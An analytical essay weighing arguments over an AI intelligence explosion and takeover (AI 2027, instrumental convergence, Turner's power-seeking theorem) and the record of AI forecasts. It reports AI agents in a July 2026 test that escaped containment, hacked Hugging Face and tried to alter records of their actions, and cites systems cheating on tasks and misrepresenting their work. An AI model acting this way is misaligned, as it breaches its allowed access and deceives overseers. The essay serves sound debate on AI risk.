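*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write in 2025, describes one catastrophe in detail. In the ending that Pinker quotes, a superintelligent AI called Consensus-1 cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle. The forecasters have since pushed their date for superintelligence back to 2034 and no longer give a date for a takeover, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026).

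The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that someone could build a superintelligence with bad goals. But Kaveh complains that scenarios in which AI kills us devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. Their writers seem to assume the world works like chess, where you can be sure that a much stronger player will beat you even if you can't predict how. Hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilization takes a long time, however clever the planner is. An AI would also have to prepare a simultaneous worldwide attack without anyone detecting it.

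Some arithmetic supports Kaveh's doubts about the date. AI-run industry that started at a thousandth of the size of the world's present industry would have to double ten times to match it. *AI 2027* leaves about two and a half years between superintelligence and the takeover, so each doubling could take no more than three months, much less time than it now takes to build one chip factory. But even at one doubling a year, AI-run industry would match the world's present industry in ten years, within most people's lifetimes. Kaveh gives good reasons to doubt a takeover by 2030, but they don't justify his "probably ever".

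A related argument is that AI needs people. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026) says AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips, technicians and fragile supply chains, among other things, and suggests that a truly intelligent machine would see that destroying them is self-defeating. This is a good reason for an AI not to attack early, but Consensus-1 attacks only after it has its own factories. Dependence protects people only while it lasts, and Smith, writing on Noahpinion, expects the kind of AI that exists now to solve even robotics.

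Physical delays also slow defensive uses of AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) argues that the usual scenarios sound much more plausible when "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". It suggests that AI might design a universal vaccine, deflect an asteroid or prevent a famine. That is possible, but a vaccine design can't protect the world until factories have made billions of doses.

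Kaveh's argument also covers only near-total extinction. A person or an AI that gained control of an existing government, with its army and power stations, wouldn't need to build a machine civilization first.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

If Pinker is right, the danger is smaller, not just further off. According to IT之家, he argues that doomsday stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He criticizes Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that a company tells to make paperclips and that sacrifices all of humanity to make more. The story also assumes that an AI would pursue one goal and ignore everything else. Pinker does worry about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents. He thinks careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control would do more to address these dangers than talk of doom.

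Pinker is right that a system can be very clever without wanting to rule anyone, but the scenarios don't require an AI that wants power for its own sake. Consensus-1 kills people because they are in its way. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more money and computers and nobody could switch it off. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

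Alexander observes in his answer to Pinker that the models best at translation and writing are also better at agency, planning over long periods and understanding their own situation. AI companies are building systems that pursue goals because customers want work done, even though intelligence may not require goals.

The most careful criticism of this reply comes from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

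- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
- They would seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad grants that power is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who argues that an AI would try to take over because power is useful has to show that it would care about almost nothing that conflicts with taking over.

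Those who expect a takeover usually answer that training often produces goals nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because its designers had rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

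The conversation shows that the model can give the right answer. That is some comfort, because many older arguments assumed that machines would take instructions too literally. But it doesn't show how the model would behave during a long task with something to gain. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, even though these systems could presumably say that people disapprove of all three.

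### A theorem about power

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. Thorstad examines a well-known result by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021, which defines the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Power is how well the agent can expect to do from its current state, averaged over all the goals it might have. E is that average, R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, and V(s) is the total reward from following the best plan that starts there. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards.

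Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, so its power, meaning the reward it can get on average, is 0.5. If it enters a room with three states and can stay in whichever it likes best, its power is 0.75. A patient agent with random goals would prefer the room to shutdown three times out of four, and more often if the room had more states. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that agents would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

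Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If a Dreamland with 96 states were added to the example, counting states would imply that the patient agent chooses it 96% of the time. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless. If it's wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states isn't much of a guide to shutdown either.

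I think this is a fair criticism of the theorem. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so what most possible goals would favor is weak evidence about the goals that training produces. But Thorstad's criticism doesn't settle which goals training produces either. His paper shows that a leading argument for catastrophe is incomplete, and whether the gap can be filled depends largely on how AI agents behave.

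### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides most often cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues write that the agents coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They see it as an early example of AI escaping containment, and fear that more capable systems could survive outside their developers' computers. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, in an interview with Yascha Mounk, instead blames "incompetence and negligence" at OpenAI. He says the company reasonably switched off its own safety controls for the test but built the test environment badly. He also objects to talk of a thousand conspirators, since the agents were one program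 running many times over. Kaplan's account explains how the agents got out and why they were willing to hack, which was their assignment, but not why they went after a target nobody had given them or tried to alter the records. METR's investigators found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. On that evidence, the agents sought access they shouldn't have had because it was useful for their task, which fits the second of Thorstad's three claims. Nothing suggests that they wanted lasting control over anyone.

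### How much power extra intelligence buys

Even an AI that wanted to take over might not be able to. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania argues that each gain in intelligence adds less power than the last. He wrote the essay in early 2023 and says his confidence in it is "pretty low". Marginal Revolution reprinted part of it in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023).

Hanania thinks extra intelligence doesn't help with most problems, because they are either too easy or too hard. Anyone of ordinary ability can understand that 5 × 5 = 25, and no amount of genius would persuade Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and play football for the Kansas City Chiefs. People notice the few problems in between, such as writing a great novel, because clever people stand out at them.

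Hanania thinks taking over the world is one of the very hard problems. A computer can master chess by playing against itself because the simulation and the game are the same thing. To practice taking over the world, it would need an accurate model of economies, governments and epidemics, and it could check the model only by experimenting on the real ones. Hanania cites Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that a system's complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each additional variable doubled the work, a computer a thousand times more powerful could handle only ten more variables. But in Hanania's own example, the number of pairs of guests at a party rises from three to fifteen when the party grows from three people to six. That is growth with roughly the square of the number of guests, which computers can handle easily.

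Other skeptics reach a similar view for different reasons. On Noahpinion, Smith quotes François Chollet's suggestion that improving intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, so that at some point little is left to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the error in human predictions comes from chance, which no intelligence can remove. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

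An AI that predicts the future poorly could still win a conflict if it predicts better than its opponents. With a 55% chance of winning each of a thousand independent contests, it would almost certainly win most of them, which is how some trading firms make money. But this advantage disappears if a single failure would ruin the plan. An AI that needed to get ten risky steps right in a row, each with a 90% chance of success, would succeed only about a third of the time. The takeover Hanania describes requires a sequence like this, and he adds that each step would be harder than the last while people had more time to respond. He concludes that a sensible AI would give up on ruling the world and concentrate on making its company more efficient. But an AI that overestimated its chances might try anyway, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

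One of Hanania's readers objects that an AI wouldn't need to manipulate politicians if it could invent new weapons. Smith adds that even if machines never become much smarter than the smartest people, companies can run as many copies of them as their data centers can hold. A state with a million first-rate hackers would be dangerous even if none of them were a superhuman genius.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) gives a different reason to separate the two. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on a party, a police force and an army that obeyed him. This supports Hanania's view that cleverness alone wouldn't allow a program in a box in Silicon Valley to take control of the Chinese government. But it also means that AI could become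 powerful without outwitting anyone, if people kept putting it in charge of things. The objection therefore counts much more strongly against a sudden takeover by a lone machine than against a gradual handover.

### Rival systems

Hanson offers the reassurance that no AI would be alone. If many companies offered similar abilities to most customers, anyone who tried to misuse them would face opponents with the same tools. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that the gap in capability is what matters between states, so China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's.

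An intelligence explosion would widen the gap between openly available models and the best closed ones. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail by about four months. If full automation cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two, as Eth and Davidson guess, the same four-month lead would be a much larger advantage.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a four-month lead |
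|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

A company that is now slightly ahead could become far stronger than its rivals even if its lead in time didn't grow. Efficiency isn't the same as military strength, though, and a sixteenfold advantage in efficiency might not be decisive. The leader would also need to keep its methods secret. Still, Hanson's objection is weakest in the fast explosion that people fear most, and much stronger if progress stays gradual.

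Rivals also have to be different enough to check one another. At Hugging Face, copies of the same model cooperated.

Hanson proposes on Overcoming Bias that governments require AI companies to carry liability insurance for about $100 billion per event, a policy that wouldn't depend on anyone's estimate of these risks. If insurers thought the danger was high, their premiums would force companies to slow down or stop. Otherwise, the companies could carry on. A 1% annual chance of a full payout would mean a premium of at least $1 billion a year. The plan would put a price on serious accidents, which nobody does well now. But it would underprice any accident that did more than $100 billion of damage, including extinction, after which nobody could collect.

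### Whether the explosion matters

In his November article on Noahpinion, Smith questions how much the debate matters. He thinks steady progress will make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, so the world will end up in much the same place with or without an intelligence explosion. He also expects smooth progress in AI to have uneven effects. Studies of electrification and of computerized machinery suggest that a technology does little for an industry until it becomes useful enough to adopt, then raises productivity very quickly, and then stops. AI could produce many such jumps, one industry at a time. The electrified factories in Narayanan's example took 40 years to arrive, so he and Smith disagree about how fast the jumps would come.

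Smith also argues that slowing AI down would do little to prevent an explosion. If one starts once AI reaches some threshold, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing it would require halting AI progress completely, which he doesn't believe anyone could arrange. Once the explosion began, safety research would immediately fall behind, unless the AI did that research itself and in effect chose its own goals.

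If Smith is right, refuting the intelligence explosion hypothesis removes much less of the danger than critics suppose, because steady progress could also give people superhuman systems they don't know how to control. At the pace Anthropic reports, the length of tasks AI can do would grow about 500-fold in the three years it might take to pass and enforce a law.

But the speed still matters. Toby Ord points out in a paper for Forethought that self-improvement may speed up AI relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. Suppose developers need three months to test each generation of AI properly. They can test every generation if a new one arrives every six months, but if one arrives every month, they have to skip most of the tests or pause, and a company that pauses may lose its lead.

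Smith accepts that slowing down could help safety research catch up if progress stays steady, but he is too quick to dismiss the same benefit before an explosion. Moving the threshold from 2032 to 2037 would roughly double the time left to prepare. Safety researchers would gain less if they rely on the same AI tools, which would also improve more slowly, but they would still have five more years to study systems that people can switch off.

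## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

Many people have made predictions about AI that are precise enough to check. The early predictions of eminent researchers were much too optimistic. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built in the twentieth century, but none was. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

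This record raises doubts about whether anyone can foresee progress in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) mentions a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and notes that AI might be even harder to predict because it relies on scientific breakthroughs. But the paper also finds hope in the very steady long-term progress of fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, and in the fact that the average of many predictions tends to be much better than one person's. Since 2022, forecasters have still made large errors about AI, mostly by underestimating it.

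### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and to try to persuade one another. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

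| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more than the experts. All four results depended on whether language models would improve quickly, so they were closer to one surprise than to four. Treated as one surprise, the average probabilities favor the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would favor them by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four results were independent.

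Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters' caution made their AI forecasts less accurate but improved their forecasts on other topics. For example, they expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

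Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But their individual forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. Those assumptions did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

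The institute also checked whether the people who did best on these questions were more or less worried about the long term. It found no significant relationship for any of the risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. It could have missed a weak relationship, since there were only 38 questions and most weren't about AI. But these scores don't show that people who fear a catastrophe are better or worse forecasters than people who don't.

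### The expert panel and the researcher survey

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

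The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the article, the test had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by any AI from three to five. Still, the experts had expected AI to take five years to reach that score.

In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

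AI researchers did worse on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof less than two years after the survey. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this in July 2025, a forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

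A median of 2054 doesn't mean the researchers ruled out an earlier date, since each could give some chance to every year. But there are other signs that answers to such surveys aren't based on much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by AI models under human direction, compares two questions from a 2023 survey. Researchers' median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for when all labor would be fully automated. Employers would need some time to replace people with better machines, but 69 years is hard to believe. In a similar survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

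### Company leaders and skeptics

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

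Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd is as hard on his own forecasts. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He gives two reasons for guessing too low. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low test scores can rise. If the odds of answering a question correctly double every few months, a score of 2% becomes roughly 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and then 40%. Someone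 who expected the first gain of two points to repeat each time would predict only 12%.

Eighteen months is a short record, and anyone who always guesses high will look accurate when progress is fast. A much bigger test of the company leaders' forecasts is also coming. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI that matched Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. If we stretch Todd's rule of thumb to cover this forecast, such AI could arrive anywhere from late 2026 to mid-2030.

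People who expect AI to disappoint also have track records. In a November 2024 talk, the commentator Ed Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and said that it, Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Dan Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* compared these claims with the companies' financial results. From 2024 to 2025, revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. All three grew even faster in the first half of 2026, and their profits also rose.

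Luu objects to Zitron's reasoning as much as to his conclusion, because Zitron inferred Meta's decline from an outside company's estimates of Facebook's users, which don't match Meta's own figures. In 2022 Luu also scored the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong and badly reasoned. Zitron's errors discredit one popular kind of skepticism about the AI business, but they have little to do with self-improvement, since Meta could go bankrupt or keep growing whether or not AI learns to do research and sets off an intelligence explosion.

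### How AI 2027 arrived at its date

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It attracted attention partly because of Daniel Kokotajlo's record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American limits on chip exports. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists Kokotajlo's mistakes. He expected a rise in AI propaganda that never came. He also thought the export limits would come in 2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

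In the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to greatly speed up AI research. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The explosion could not start until a "superhuman coder" arrived. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that can do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of the project's two methods for predicting when it would arrive extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons.

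1. The forecasters started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which was doubling every 4.5 months.
2. They chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. One forecaster picked a month and a half of human work, another ten years.
3. They extended the trend to that point and then shortened the wait, because AI would increasingly help with the research.

For the third step they gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even without any help from AI. On that curve, n doublings take

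4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

However large n gets, the total never exceeds 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

### The dispute over the curve

A physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of this model, arguing that the choice of curve largely determined the result. The table illustrates the problem by showing how long the curve takes to reach 250 hours, about a month and a half of work, from different starting points, leaving out AI's help with research.

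| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 17 years | 45 months |

If AI could manage only tasks that take a person 15 billionths of a second, the superhuman coder would arrive just 16 months later.

titotal also showed that very different curves fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while another gave a horizon of only a few months at that date. And the assumption about AI's help didn't match the past. Run backward, it implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at between 3% and 30%.

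Eli Lifland, who worked on both the model and the scenario, conceded several mistakes, paid titotal $500 for finding them and moved his dates back by a year or two. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that longer tasks eventually stop being much harder. An AI that can do a 100-year project probably needs few new skills to do a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one-day to ten-day projects may take many. He said that without such a curve, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but the chance would still be above 10%.

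Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the forecasters should have allowed for more uncertainty and that a starting value of 15 nanoseconds breaks the model. But he thought titotal was demanding the precision of physics from a forecast, when people have to make decisions about AI with or without a precise model. He also saw no reason for the curve to fit the distant past, because the acceleration was meant to begin about now.

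Mowshowitz is right that a model needn't work for absurd inputs, but this one's output barely changes across reasonable ones either. If AI's horizon in 2025 had been 4 minutes instead of 15, that would have delayed the accelerating curve from reaching 250 hours by only three months. The forecast date therefore depended little on evidence about what AI could do at the time, and mostly on the forecasters' belief that doublings would keep getting quicker. titotal showed how much the forecast depended on that belief but didn't show that the belief was false. FutureSearch (2025), a coauthor of the timeline model, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

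### Later dates, then earlier ones

The team has since changed its forecast several times. A new model in December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that this was largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (January 2026), gave the model's representative dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Other people were moving their dates later too. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that they were realizing how uneven AI's abilities were, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

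The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The team defines an automated coder as an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They gave most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2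 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If AI were making programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation would give May 2029.

This method is an improvement because it doesn't depend on a curve that runs to infinity. But the figures for the doubling time come mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and programmers have previously misjudged how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, speedups and revenue, gave him nearly the same date, but the agreement is less impressive because he guessed the inputs to all three.

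The biggest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than an automated coder, yet they expect it sooner than Kokotajlo's April forecast for the automated coder.

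Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Others in AI safety made similar changes. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano said in a podcast that AI might take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people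 are overreacting.

These forecasts shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. They mostly respond to one report, whose most important evidence Anthropic redacted, and the forecasters know one another well. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, as Mother Jones notes. The claim of a five-month lead is also uncertain, because at the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, the speedup due to AI would be only about 1.2 times.

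In a year and a half, this team's estimates for closely related milestones have moved several years later and then earlier again. Forecasters should revise their estimates when new evidence arrives, but the size of these revisions suggests that the latest date could easily be wrong by several years.

### How closely events have followed AI 2027

In their August update, before METR's assessment, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures they included. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

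The scenario did well on Chinese AI models, which it placed about six months behind the best American ones. A capability index put the gap at about four months, although the forecasters suspect it is larger. The scenario did less well on politics and security. It predicted that China would have merged its AI projects into one by mid-2026 and that American companies would be secure against certain attackers, but neither was true. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* identifies public attention as the biggest error, since the survey used to measure it had shown no increase.

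Whether *AI 2027* looks too slow or much too fast depends on the measure. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, by Todd's figures. But Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice.

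### What experts and superforecasters expect now

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives far later dates than the AI Futures Project. In April and May 2026, it asked its members about AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

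Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance of such AI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is only a rough guide because the medians come from separate questions. An intelligence explosion in the next few years would almost certainly produce such AI well before 2039, so the typical expert seems to think one is unlikely. However, the survey had no direct question about this, and it came six months before METR's assessment.

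The panel's shorter-range answers are harder to defend. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In May 2026 the 80% time horizon was already 3.1 hours. Even if it doubled every seven months, the slower pace METR reported in 2025, it would reach eight hours in about ten months. So both groups were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown.

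When the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040, superforecasters and experts both expected a larger impact than before, and the superforecasters' views had shifted about twice as much. The experts still thought AI's impact would most likely be comparable to that of electricity, which they gave a 35% chance. They gave an 11% chance that AI would matter as much as the rise of humans.

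### Why benchmark forecasts are weak evidence

Most AI forecasting questions that have been resolved were about how high AI would score on some test within a few years. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and someone who expects steady exponential growth can make the same forecast on such a question. When they do, a correct forecast isn't evidence for one view over the other.

*AI 2027* relied on an accelerating curve for AI's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete. The curve started at 15 minutes, the time horizon of a model released in February 2025. Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in April 2026, between 13 and 14 months later. This should have taken about 14 months on the accelerating curve, or about 16 with a steady doubling time of 4.5 months. The result fits the accelerating curve slightly better, but METR changed its set of tasks in between, and a difference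 of two months is far smaller than the uncertainty in either measurement. By the end of 2028, the time horizon would be about 250 hours with steady doubling and close to infinity on the accelerating curve.

Astral Codex Ten, quoted in the wiki entry *AI 2027*, similarly argued that the scenario's early successes may be weak evidence for its later predictions. The predictions for August 2025 came true about a month late, but most of them only extended benchmark trends. The later ones depend on a more controversial theory of self-improvement.

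Benchmarks mostly cover tasks whose results can be checked. A forecaster who predicted every coding score correctly might still be wrong about medicine or management, because what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities could accelerate sharply while broad ones improved at the usual rate.

The record counts against the objection that an intelligence explosion won't happen because AI will soon stop improving. People who predicted such a stop have been wrong repeatedly, and systems able to do much of AI research now look closer than most forecasters expected. Whether those systems would set off a self-sustaining loop is a separate question, and few people have made checkable forecasts about it.

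The most relevant forecasts are those of how much AI would speed up its own development, and these were also too low if METR is right. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Even Kokotajlo, one of the boldest forecasters of an explosion, had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported. These misses are better evidence about the feedback loop than any benchmark score, but they all depend on the same uncertain measurement at one company.

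Better tests are coming. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be checked that year, unless companies slow down on purpose. The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

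## Whether forecasters' experience and credentials should count

Almost nobody has a tested record of predicting how much AI will speed up its own development, so people deciding whether to believe in an intelligence explosion often look at who else does. The believers include the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of several AI companies, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree. Critics and defenders of the hypothesis disagree about whether the believers' backgrounds are evidence for or against it.

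### The case for deferring

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how laypeople should decide which of several rival experts to believe. This is hard because anyone able to check the experts' reasoning would hardly need the experts. The intelligence explosion is an especially hard case because assessing it properly takes some knowledge of machine learning, growth economics, chip supply and computer security, and few people know about all four.

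In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence is imminent but says it would be wrong to dismiss the idea, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. He gives more weight to the arguments and to trends in what AI can do. This seems right, because the opinions of well-informed people are good evidence that an idea deserves a hearing but much weaker evidence that it is true.

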